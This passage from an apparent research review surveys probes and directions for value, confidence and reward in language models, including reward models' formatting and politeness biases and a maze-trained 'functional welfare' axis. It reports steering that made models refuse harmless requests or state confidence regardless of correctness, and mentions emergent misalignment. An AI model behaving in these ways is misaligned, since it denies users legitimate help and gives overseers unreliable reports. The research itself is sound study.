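2. They had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 300 games in Qwen's style. The player guesses wrongly at first, discovers the criterion at a randomly chosen paragraph, and from then on satisfies it on the first try.
3. They ran Qwen on these games and took the first paragraph after the discovery. They split its tokens at the one that satisfies the criterion.
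4. They subtracted the average activation before that token from the average after it, and averaged the result over all games.

If the player has worked out the dash rule and writes "The train was late – by an hour", the tokens of "The train was late" count as before and those of "by an hour" as after. Writing $C$ for the set of games, the direction is

$$v = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \left( \mu_c^{\text{after}} - \mu_c^{\text{before}} \right)$$

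Jiang and colleagues score a passage by averaging the cosine similarity between $v$ and the activation at each token. On games with 25 new criteria, this score separated the tokens after the key token from those before it with an AUROC above 0.95 at layers 21 and 22. The same procedure in a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave an AUROC of about 0.8 on new criteria.

This test shows that the direction isn't tied to dashes or gemstones, but it doesn't show that the direction represents value. The "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracks position would also pass the test. By this point the player has also stated the right criterion, so success is likely on both sides of the dash, and the contrast may capture having just done what the game requires rather than expecting to do it.

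Jiang and colleagues also checked which words the direction makes more likely. They point to encouraging ones, such as the Chinese for "bonus points" and "figure out a way", but the top two mean "other problems" and "omission". The main evidence for calling this direction a value axis is how it behaves outside the game.

### Mathematics and code

The mathematics test used 455 problems from the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. After Qwen had attempted each problem, Jiang and colleagues asked whether it thought its answer was correct. They inserted "yes" or "no" as the reply and found that the value was higher on "yes". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the value was higher on "no", so the direction doesn't simply track agreement.

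They also sampled the model's own reply 100 times per problem. Value just before the reply separated the problems on which Qwen mostly answered "yes" from the rest, with an AUROC above 0.75. Value was also lower in attempts that contained phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually", and it fell sharply just before the model changed course. These attempts tend to be longer, but the difference remained when they compared attempts at the same length, so position in the text can't explain it.

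The code experiment compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with corrupted versions. Value was higher for the correct solution in every category of corruption, but the size of the difference varied widely. Shuffling the lines gave a difference of 1.05 standard deviations, and replacing the variable names with single letters gave 0.69. If the scores are normally distributed, these correspond to AUROCs of about 0.77 and 0.69. Logical bugs and syntax errors were harder to detect.

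A program with one-letter variable names still works, so if the direction tracked whether code will succeed, renaming variables should matter less than adding a bug. The results are at least as consistent with a direction that tracks whether code looks orderly and familiar.

Adding the value direction made Qwen more likely to say that a partial solution would reach the right answer, and less likely to backtrack. Subtracting it had the opposite effects. In programming tasks, steering towards high value produced shorter programs with fewer comments, while steering towards low value produced long, rambling comments.

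In one of their examples, steering changes the program Qwen writes but does not make it correct. The task is to decide whether repeatedly sorting parts of one string into ascending order can produce another. Qwen's unsteered program would wrongly classify changing "12" into "21" as possible. The high-value program uses the same faulty algorithm without the type annotations. The low-value program includes a long explanation but is also wrong, since it would classify changing "21" into "12" as impossible. Jiang and colleagues report the effects of steering on confidence, backtracking and explanation, but not on accuracy.

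### What training does to value

Post-training could change what a model treats as success. Jiang and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. They trained 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick one arbitrary word, such as "accordion", from a list. After training, the copies picked their word 88% of the time, up from 27%.

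The researchers then inserted each word on the list as the model's answer and measured its value. The preferred word had the highest value in 21% of trials before training, close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. Its value also rose in ordinary sentences, by about 25 times as much as the value of control words. Training ten copies to avoid a word increased the share of trials in which that word had the lowest value from 21.9% to 27.3%.

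The effect also appeared in unrelated work. When asked to use their preferred word in variable names, the trained models wrote code with fewer comments and less explanation, as they did under positive steering. Control words had no such effect, and avoided words had the opposite effect. A habit that training happened to reward can therefore make a model write as if it were more confident about a different task. This is a serious problem for interpreting the direction as a sign of correctness.

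However, value doesn't seem to drive the choice of word. The trained models nearly always chose the preferred word, but it had the highest value in only about a third of trials. Its value also hardly changed when the word appeared in the user's list instead of the model's answer (19.3% to 20.2%, in ten of the models).

Jiang and colleagues built a second direction, which behaved differently, by comparing the whole paragraph after the first success with the successful paragraph. After preference training, this "boundary" direction favoured the preferred word in the user's list as well as in the answer. Adding it to an option in the list raised the rate at which the untrained model chose that option from 37.7% to 44.1%, while adding the value direction did not raise it. The boundary direction therefore seems to track how desirable an option is, while the value direction, found in the same game,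 seems to track how the model's own attempt is going. Both readings are tentative, but the difference is evidence against a single evaluative direction.

Ordinary fine-tuning had a narrower effect. Training on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) or science questions (ARC) raised the value of reference answers to new questions from the same benchmark, but did not raise it for answers to MATH-500, a harder set of problems. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as the model growing more confident where its ability has improved. However, the fine-tuned models had also learned the style of the reference answers, so familiarity could have raised the values without any change in expected success.

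They also measured value at the end of about 57,000 prompts people had sent to chatbots. Requests to extract information from a supplied text scored high. The question "is Taiwan China?" scored among the lowest, as did requests for a paragraph about Austria or a synopsis of *Swan Lake*, though a chatbot could hardly fail at the last two. Low value may sometimes mean that a task has no clear standard of success. The base model showed none of these trends, but the researchers scored it with the direction from the post-trained model, which may fit the base model less well.

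Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all of their evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, that a value axis can reasonably be constructed in many ways, and that theirs may include quirks of the game. They chose most of their tests because they had strong expectations about the outcome. Other research makes it more plausible that models track their chances of success. According to Jiang and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang et al., 2025) showed that the activations of reasoning models encode whether the upcoming answer will be correct. Jiang and colleagues suggest that such signals may be components of a more general value direction, but they did not compare the directions.

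### Neurons for value and for surprise

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe on the definition of value itself. Their probe is a small two-layer network, so it isn't limited to a single direction. It learns to make its estimates consistent from one step to the next and to match the final reward. The error it minimises is

$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

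and, at the last step, the actual reward minus the estimate. If an attempt's value falls from 0.7 to 0.2 after a bad step, $\delta$ is −0.5 (with $\gamma$ = 1). Reinforcement learning calls this a temporal-difference error, and in animals, dopamine neurons appear to signal something similar.

Xu and colleagues then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those it weighted least. The few dozen that remained, less than 1% of the residual stream's numbers, predicted success about as well as the full set. The researchers call these value neurons, but other numbers may contain copies of the same signal.

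At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, value neurons predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. The linear question-only probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues scored 0.60, the model's stated confidence 0.52, and question length 0.62. The value neurons had an advantage in this comparison because their scores come from the best pruning level. Even so, question length predicted success better than they did in the smallest model on both benchmarks. At the end of the answer, the value neurons' AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

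Setting the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero greatly reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks but not on factual recall:

| Benchmark | Normal accuracy | Without value neurons |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC (science questions) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions (factual recall) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

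Removing random neurons had almost no effect on MATH500, so the value neurons clearly matter for reasoning, but they could matter for some reason other than value. Small disturbances also have many more chances to add up in a long solution than in a short factual answer, which could produce the contrast in the table. Xu and colleagues call the causal evidence preliminary and mention that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations.

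To find neurons that track surprise, the researchers estimated the chance of success at the end of each paragraph of a solution by sampling many continuations and counting how many succeeded. They then trained a second probe to predict the jumps in this estimate between paragraphs. One of the resulting "dopamine neurons" spiked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made an error. Across all layers, the average rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the measured jumps was only 0.28, even though the researchers kept only jumps larger than 0.3.

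Xu and colleagues could still use this probe to improve accuracy. They had models generate four candidates for each next paragraph and keep the one the probe scored highest. With this method, average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when choosing at random and 67.3% when the model rated the candidates itself. A probe trained on MATH500 also helped on GSM8K, though both datasets consist of math problems.

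### How a model arrives at the confidence it states

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it how likely its answer is to be correct, but the replies are often uninformative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are correct.

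*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model computes its stated confidence only when asked, or evaluates each answer automatically and retrieves the result later. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own answers, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence. Because the model can't attend to later tokens, the activation at the line break can reflect the question and answer but not the request that follows.

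Steering at the line break changed the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21–25. Steering at the last token before the rating worked only in layers 30–35, and steering at the token right after the line break had no effect. When the researchers copied the line-break activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying from another high-confidence question had no such effect.

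With a shorter prompt, blocking the last token from attending to the question and answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did. Blocking its attention to the line break changed it in about 21%. The model evidently evaluates the answer just after writing it and later retrieves at least part of this evaluation.

Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures of token probability together explained 10%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model's evaluation of its answer reflects more than how fluently it produced the answer. But stated confidence was slightly worse than average token probability at predicting correctness, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

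Stated confidence can also be steered. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji et al., 2025), cited by Jiang and colleagues, found that a single linear feature governs how much uncertainty a model expresses, and that intervening on it reduces hallucinations. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) built a confidence direction from mathematics problems by contrasting high and low stated confidence on the same question. Subtracting or adding this direction moved average confidence on trivia questions between 6% and 77% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only between 53% and 64% in Qwen2.5-7B.

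Miao and Ungar also trained a probe to predict how often a model gets a question right over 50 attempts. In Qwen, its predictions correlated with the actual success rate at 0.80. The directions for accuracy and for stated confidence were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model contains this information but does not use it when stating its confidence.

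The near-zero cosine is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two probes came from different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a rating, and ordinary cosines can hide shared structure. When Miao and Ungar used differences of means instead, the cosine reached +0.26 for a model that only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 for a model that solved the problem and rated its confidence in one reply. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the accuracy probe improved calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual success rates) by a factor of four to seven, so the probe contains information that the model's stated confidence lacks. However, the probe is applied at the end of the prompt, before the model answers, so it only forecasts success on a question.

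### Deciding whether to answer

Stated confidence might instead reflect how ready a model is to stand by its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this by having models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. Only later did he show each model its answer and let it choose between giving that answer to a user and abstaining with "I don't know". For each measure of confidence he computed

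$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Across four models and two question sets, the confidence that models stated on a labelled scale predicted their decisions better than it predicted whether their answers were correct, with a median gap of +0.13. The median gap was only +0.02 for the probability a model gave to its chosen option. This probability also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62–0.80 compared with 0.53–0.65. In reasoning models, the gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 cases.

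A gap alone proves little, because it can appear even when a model's stated confidence is only a rough estimate of correctness. For example, if stated confidence predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.65 and the model abstains whenever that confidence is below 60%, stated confidence would predict abstention perfectly, giving a gap of +0.35. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each measure that the other could predict and tested what remained. The table gives median AUROCs.

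| What remains of | Predicting correctness | Predicting abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without option probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Option probability, without stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Stated confidence thus contains something that predicts the decision but is unrelated to correctness. Kumaran interprets this as a separate signal of readiness to commit, but a mistaken estimate of correctness could produce the same pattern. If the model's estimate for an answer is too high, and both its stated confidence and its later decision depend on that estimate, the error will predict the decision but not whether the answer is correct. Removing the option probability would leave exactly this error.

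The gap is larger in the activations. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe just after the answer predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, before the prompt had mentioned abstaining. A probe for correctness reached 0.66. Some gap is unavoidable because the model's own state determines its decision but not the facts. However, the components for decision and correctness were roughly perpendicular, and steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained. A probe for correctness can also follow the model's commitment to an answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe after Qwen2.5-7B's first answer in a dialogue and then held the probe fixed. The probe's readings moved with the answer the model kept.

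### Holding correctness or confidence fixed

A model can be confident in a wrong answer or hesitant about a right one. One way to separate confidence from correctness is to compare only wrong answers, because any differences a probe finds among them cannot be differences in correctness. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) did this with Gemma 3 27B, which answered 75.5% of 7,227 trivia questions correctly. When shown its own answers and asked whether they were right, the model accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones.

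Among the wrong answers, token probability did not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.481), but the model's earlier stated confidence did (0.737). A linear probe at the line break after the answer predicted rejection better, with an AUROC of 0.958 in the main comparison and 0.892 in another analysis of the same errors. The activations therefore contain a strong signal of whether the model will reject an answer, and this signal varies even among answers that are all wrong.

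They also contain a little information about the facts. When the model revised its wrong answers, about a third of the new ones were right. The probe predicted which revisions would succeed with an AUROC of 0.614, and 0.774 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Stated confidence and token probabilities helped little or not at all. The signal for rejecting an answer carried over from trivia to a task about whether one sentence follows from another, but the directions for correctable errors were specific to each task. In Lu's experiment, too, the model's verdict generalised better than the signal closer to the facts.

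The converse test is to hold confidence fixed and check whether the activations still differ between right and wrong answers. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) trained linear probes only on answers that a model had marked as confident, and the probes began to separate right from wrong answers in the middle layers. This shows that the activations can contain information beyond the stated confidence. But the answers were to different questions, so the probes may have detected how difficult each question was rather than whether the answer was right. A stricter test would compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question, given with equal confidence.

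Probes trained to detect uncertainty do not necessarily detect errors. *The Confidence Manifold* trained some probes on semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. These probes failed to separate right from wrong answers, while probes trained on correctness labels succeeded. The mismatch was especially large on TruthfulQA, where models are often confidently and consistently wrong.

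Probes trained on correctness labels don't always outperform measures of confidence, though. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) found no consistent advantage in six diffusion models for code, which refine a whole program over several passes instead of writing it token by token. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that a probe trained on final correctness failed to detect errors more often when the model lacked the necessary abilities than when it came close to succeeding. If that pattern is general, such probes are least reliable on the tasks a model is furthest from being able to do.

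Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the value axis separates right from wrong answers at equal confidence. On the AIME problems, they compared its readings with Qwen's assessments of its answers, not with the answers' actual correctness. With their existing data, they could group attempts according to how often Qwen labeled its answer correct, then compare the axis readings for right and wrong answers within each group. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the axis adds no information about correctness beyond Qwen's stated belief. Researchers have made a comparison at equal confidence for the functional welfare axis, a related direction found through reinforcement learning.

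## Reward models, and what training on reward changes

The functional welfare axis comes from an experiment in which researchers trained models on reward in a maze. Chat models also train on reward, much of it from a separate network called a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. A reward model must therefore contain a direction for good answers, but this is weaker evidence for a general notion of quality than it seems.

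### How a reward model scores an answer

An ordinary language model ends by turning its final activation into a probability for every possible next token. A reward model has a different last step. It takes the activation $h$ at the end of the question and answer and computes one number:

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

The vector $w$ and the layers below it learn together from pairs of answers to the same question, in which people or another AI system have marked the better one. The gap between the two scores gives the predicted probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B:

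$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability of the raters' actual choice. If answer A scores 2.3 and answer B scores 1.2, the gap is 1.1 and the predicted probability that raters prefer A is 75%. The loss is 0.29 if they did prefer A and 1.39 if they preferred B.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so the offset $b$ cancels, as does anything else that depends on the question alone. Adding 10 points to the score of every answer to a history question would leave the loss unchanged, so training does not push the model to score history essays and computer programs on a common scale of quality.

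Training a reward model pushes a single vector $w$ to rank answers well in every subject, so the model has a quality direction by construction. As with any joint fit, though, $w$ could be the sum of unrelated features, such as one for whether a program runs and one for whether a reply is polite. Unlike fitting a pooled probe, training a reward model can also change the activations until one vector fits them.

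Since each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the score is also a sum of contributions:

$$r = w \cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell} \left( w \cdot \text{attention}_\ell + w \cdot \text{MLP}_\ell \right) + b$$

Nadaf (2026) used this sum in *reward-lens* to follow the score through two open reward models with 32 layers each. In Skywork-Reward, the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. The depth was nearly the same for helpfulness, safety and correctness. The model may form one judgement of quality late, or it may form separate judgements earlier along other directions, which the last layers then add up along $w$. Projections onto $w$ can't distinguish these possibilities, because they miss anything stored along other directions.

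A component's contribution also poorly predicts its causal effect on the score. Nadaf replaced each component's output, one at a time, with its output for the other answer in the pair and measured the change in the score. Across components, the rank correlation between this effect and the contribution along $w$ was −0.26 in Skywork-Reward and −0.03 in the other model, ArmoRM.

ArmoRM scores each answer on 19 objectives, and a gating network weights the scores according to the prompt. The direction for a good answer at the model's output therefore changes with the prompt, and Nadaf had to use the average of the 19 objectives' directions as a stand-in.

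### Features below the score

Sparse autoencoders can show what goes into a score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into a reward model, which they call SARM. They cut off a Llama-3 model at its middle layer, attached the autoencoder there, and trained the model on ordinary preference pairs. The score is a weighted sum of the features active at the last token:

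$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its learned weight. A language model, GPT-4o, then described the features from the texts that activate them. Four of the examples are:

| Texts that activate the feature | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.0 |
| Privacy, respect and responsible communication | +7.1 |
| Insults and offensive remarks | −8.3 |
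| Advice on hacking, theft and other harm | −8.8 |

None of these features represents quality in general. The first seems to detect technical work rather than correctness, and the texts that activate it include sentences that only state a final answer in a box.

Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. The scores of preferred answers to safety questions rose, while other scores hardly changed. The formula nearly guarantees this, because changing $w_i$ affects only answers on which feature $i$ is active. The result confirms that the feature is selective for safe answers, but it doesn't show that a conventional reward model works the same way.

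The largest version of SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for the conventional Skywork model. Replacing the pretrained features with a random layer of the same size lowered SARM's score to 68.4. A reward model can thus rank answers well by adding up many specific features, without a single underlying feature for quality.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, examined conventional reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which they had trained on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's activations and ranked its features by how differently they respond to preferred and rejected answers:

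$$s_i = \frac{a_i^+ - a_i^-}{a_i^+ + a_i^- + C}$$

Here $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are feature $i$'s total activation on preferred and rejected answers, and the constant $C$ keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the top features for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 of the dictionary's 16,384 features with the highest rating. The top-ranked one responds to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

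To test these features, the researchers flipped the labels on a small share of the training pairs in which the features most clearly favoured the preferred answer. Reward models trained on the altered data became much worse at safety comparisons but hardly worse at judging ordinary chat. This is some evidence that the two judgements are separate, since we might expect both to get worse if they relied on one notion of quality. The evidence is only moderate because a model could also keep a general notion of quality and learn an exception for unsafe requests.

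Some features that influence a score have nothing to do with quality. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 500 answers in two versions with the same words, one with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold type, and one in plain text. They selected the ten autoencoder features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. Such features were concentrated in layers 1–3, long before the model computes the score.

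The researchers then set these ten features to zero in six reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on the RM-Bench benchmark. In its Easy comparisons the right answer tends to be better formatted, in its Hard ones the wrong answer is, and in its Normal ones both answers are formatted alike. The table gives the average accuracy of the six models.

| Comparison | Before | After removing the format features |
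|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Normal | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard | 46.2% | 53.5% |

Before the intervention, the models did worse than guessing on the Hard comparisons, so formatting often outweighed correctness. Removing ten features narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard from 42 points to about 30, so most of formatting's influence remained. The intervention also worked on a bias toward politeness. Adding polite phrases to the wrong answers lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and removing the politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

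Sun and colleagues also tried to remove formatting with a single direction per layer, by subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations. Overall accuracy fell to 48–60%. They conclude that formatting and content are too entangled to separate without sparse features. However, they subtracted the same vector from both formatted and plain answers, which leaves the difference between them unchanged at that layer. The rankings changed only because later layers processed the shifted activations poorly. Ablating the direction would be a fairer comparison, because it would remove more from the formatted answers.

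### Ranking answers in different subjects

A reward model that had learned a general notion of quality should be useful in every subject. Before the intervention, the six models in Sun and colleagues' experiment averaged 92% on safety, 69% on chat, 62% on mathematics and 55% on code. Guessing would give 50% in each. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow diverse preferences, reports a similar weakness. The best of the 24 models it tested ranked 70% of pairs correctly. The best model that outputs a single numerical score reached 66% on reasoning, about seven points below its results on chat and safety.

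A reward model with only one notion of quality would still rank programs badly if it couldn't distinguish working programs from broken ones, so uneven accuracy doesn't prove that reward models have several such notions. Comparing different reward models is more informative. Zhang and colleagues list RewardBench 2 scores for eight conventional open models. Of these, RAMO scores highest on safety (97.6) and lowest on mathematics (56.3), while ArmoRM scores lowest on safety (82.2) and second highest on mathematics (66.1). Both are built on Llama models of about the same size.

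Across all eight models, the rank correlation between safety and mathematics scores is about −0.7. If the two judgements relied mostly on one shared ability, models good at one should tend to be good at the other. But eight models are a small sample, and differences in their training data may explain the pattern.

*Reward Auditor* (2025) measures how much reward models' judgements deteriorate when test examples are altered in ways that shouldn't matter. The models held up well in mathematics and code but often failed in chat and safety. This is compatible with the RM-Bench results, which seem to show the opposite, because a model whose original judgements on code were already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose.

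The best evidence on generality comes from training a reward model in one subject and testing it in others. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes such a test of a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. After training on mathematics, the model also worked in physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history.

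The direction Armstrong and colleagues found using science questions had the opposite pattern, helping more with history than with physics. Both results are consistent with a divide between questions that require calculation and questions that require recall, since a model trained to check mathematical steps should do well where answers depend on calculation.

### Reading a reward from an ordinary model

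A full reward model may be unnecessary if the model that writes an answer already contains the information needed to score it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, tested this with a linear method called SWIFT. For each token $t$ of a solution, it computes a reward $r_t$ and a weight $g_t$ between 0 and 1 from the activations at all layers. The score is the weighted average:

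$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

The weights let the score depend mainly on the tokens that matter. SWIFT has at most 300,000 parameters, while the six reward models it was compared with have about 7 to 13 billion.

Guo and colleagues had three models write up to 64 solutions to each problem, then kept the one that SWIFT or a reward model scored highest. On MATH, a set of competition problems, SWIFT's choices were right 57.5% of the time on average, compared with 52.9% for the best of the six reward models. On GSM8K, which is easier, SWIFT's choices were right 89.0% of the time, compared with 85.4%. Part of SWIFT's advantage comes from training on the same dataset and on the same models' solutions. When Guo and colleagues trained one of the reward models this way, it reached 88.4% on GSM8K but only 51.1% on MATH.

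The candidate solutions all answer the same question, so SWIFT can't have succeeded by detecting which questions are easy. SWIFT also trains on the kind of solution it scores, which may be why it could choose among a model's own answers while Armstrong and colleagues' direction could not.

Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT separately for each dataset, on 6,000 problems with eight solutions each. They show that a probe that takes little compute can replace a reward model on a familiar task with an answer key. The main attraction of a general direction is that one probe could replace the reward model on every task, which they don't show.

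A probe trained on correct and incorrect solutions can also learn to detect unfinished ones, since a solution that never reaches an answer is always marked wrong. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found this problem in an apparent signal for good reasoning. They took solutions that a model had written during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3, and labelled 1,000 with a reward of at least 2 as good reasoning and 1,000 with at most 0.5 as bad.

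Next, they trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these texts. They measured how well the two classes form separate clusters using the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfect separation and about 0 for none. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features, but 0.79 after they kept only the features that individually separated the classes and mapped those to fewer dimensions. Because they chose and tested the features on the same texts, the high score was partly guaranteed.

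They then checked how well simple classifiers could separate the classes without using any activations:

| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases in the solution | 0.84 |
| The same, without digits and answer formatting | 0.83 |
| Length, whether the reasoning section is closed, and whether there is a boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length alone | 0.60 |

About 99% of the good solutions contained a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. An autoencoder that other researchers had trained on ordinary text didn't separate good solutions from bad ones at all. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their features mostly detect whether a solution is complete.

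Completeness clearly explains part of the result, but probably not all of it. The word-based classifier still scored 0.83 without the answer formatting, so the two classes must differ in other ways, perhaps in the topics of their problems. The 0.70 score for the structural cues is also imprecise, with a reported spread of ±0.20. Comparing complete right and wrong solutions to the same problem would control for both completeness and topic.

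### Training in a maze of neutral symbols

Useful or correct text already has associations with other good things, and these can affect what a model learns when people reward that text. Such associations may explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as insecure code makes a model behave badly in general. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) tried to study reward without these associations.

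They trained several language models to move through a maze of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning. Reaching a triangular ruler, for example, earned a reward, reaching a card index brought a penalty, and receipts marked the neutral path. After training, they averaged the activations for moves that led to each symbol. Writing these averages as $\mu_+$ (rewarded), $\mu_-$ (punished) and $\mu_0$ (neutral), the two vectors are

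$$v_+ = \mu_+ - \frac{\mu_- + \mu_0}{2} \qquad v_- = \mu_- - \frac{\mu_+ + \mu_0}{2}$$

The vectors had wide effects on tasks unrelated to the maze. Adding the punishment vector made the models describe their state in negative terms, backtrack excessively, refuse harmless requests and express uncertainty. It also made words for failure and impossibility more probable. The punishment vector aligned with the models' representations of negative emotions. The reward vector had the opposite effects and raised the models' confidence whether or not their answers were correct. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, so Han and colleagues treat them as the ends of a single axis.

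They call it a functional welfare axis because it makes a model behave as if things were going well or badly for its goals. The term refers only to behaviour, and they don't claim that the models experience anything. The axis's effects on confidence and backtracking resemble those of Jiang and colleagues' value axis, but only a direct comparison in the same model could show whether the two overlap.

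The axis also tracks correctness. On mathematics problems and MMLU exam questions, activations projected more strongly onto the reward vector for right answers and onto the punishment vector for wrong ones. Han and colleagues tested whether this difference only reflected confidence by comparing right and wrong answers within groups of similar confidence. The difference remained, so the axis seems to contain information about correctness beyond the measured confidence.

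This test is stricter than most of the tests on confidence and value, but it has gaps. Answers in the same group still vary somewhat in confidence, and no single measure captures everything a model represents about its own certainty. The axis could also reflect difficulty if the right and wrong answers in a group belong to different questions.

Han and colleagues argue that training did not create the axis. When they added the vectors from a maze-trained model to the original model, they found the same effects on sentiment, confidence, backtracking and refusal. The axis also tracked correctness in the original model. Models with only pretraining showed the same effects, so the axis can't come from chat training.

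As a control, the researchers computed vectors for the same symbols in models that hadn't trained in the maze. These vectors had little relation to pleasant or unpleasant emotions, as expected if the symbols had no meaning for the models before training. Most plausibly, training linked the symbols to a direction the models already used for success and failure.

Another control swapped the rewarded and punished symbols. The results stayed the same, so they don't depend on a difference between the ruler and card index symbols. They also held across model families, model sizes and reinforcement learning algorithms. They largely persisted when reinforcement learning was replaced with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples instead of rewards. Reward is therefore probably not essential, and learning to reach one symbol and avoid another may be enough to connect them to the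 axis.

### How the vectors were built

In an online discussion of the study, a reader asked why Han and colleagues used neutral moves to build the vectors. Without them, the reward vector would be $\mu_+ - \mu_-$ and the punishment vector $\mu_- - \mu_+$, which are opposite by definition. Han replied that they included the neutral moves mainly to make it meaningful to test whether the two vectors point in opposite directions.

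Even with the neutral moves included, the formula tends to make the reward and punishment vectors point in opposing directions. If the three kinds of move have the averages (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are all equally far apart, the reward and punishment vectors are (1, −½, −½) and (−½, 1, −½). Their cosine is −0.5, although reward and punishment have no special relation in this example. The natural baseline is therefore −0.5 rather than 0.

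Another part of Han's reply largely answers this objection. The researchers also measured both vectors from the average of the neutral moves alone, as $\mu_+ - \mu_0$ and $\mu_- - \mu_0$. Three equally spaced averages would give the vectors a cosine of +0.5, but they still pointed in opposite directions. The neutral average lies somewhere between the other two, although Han described the arrangement as more of a triangle than a straight line.

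*functional-wellbeing*, an outside replication by davidafrica, supports the main result but shows that it depends on how well the model learns the maze. The cosines are averaged over the late layers because the vectors in early layers mostly reflect which emoji is present.

| Model | Cosine between reward and punishment vectors |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.54 |
| Qwen3-14B, early in training | +0.15 |
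| Qwen3-14B, later in training | −0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, which did not master the maze | +0.09 |

The cosine for the larger Qwen model matches the −0.85 that davidafrica gives for the original study. The cosine for Qwen3-4B is barely beyond the −0.5 baseline, so the steering effects are better evidence for an axis in that model. The single Llama run doesn't show that Llama models lack the axis, since that model never learned the task that would connect the symbols to the axis.

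The same reader asked whether the trained models see themselves as seeking the rewarded symbol. Han had designed some questions to test this, but the results were unclear. His impression was that the models do not "like" the symbol outside the maze, though he hadn't studied this rigorously. Learning to pursue something in one setting may therefore engage the axis without creating a general preference for it.

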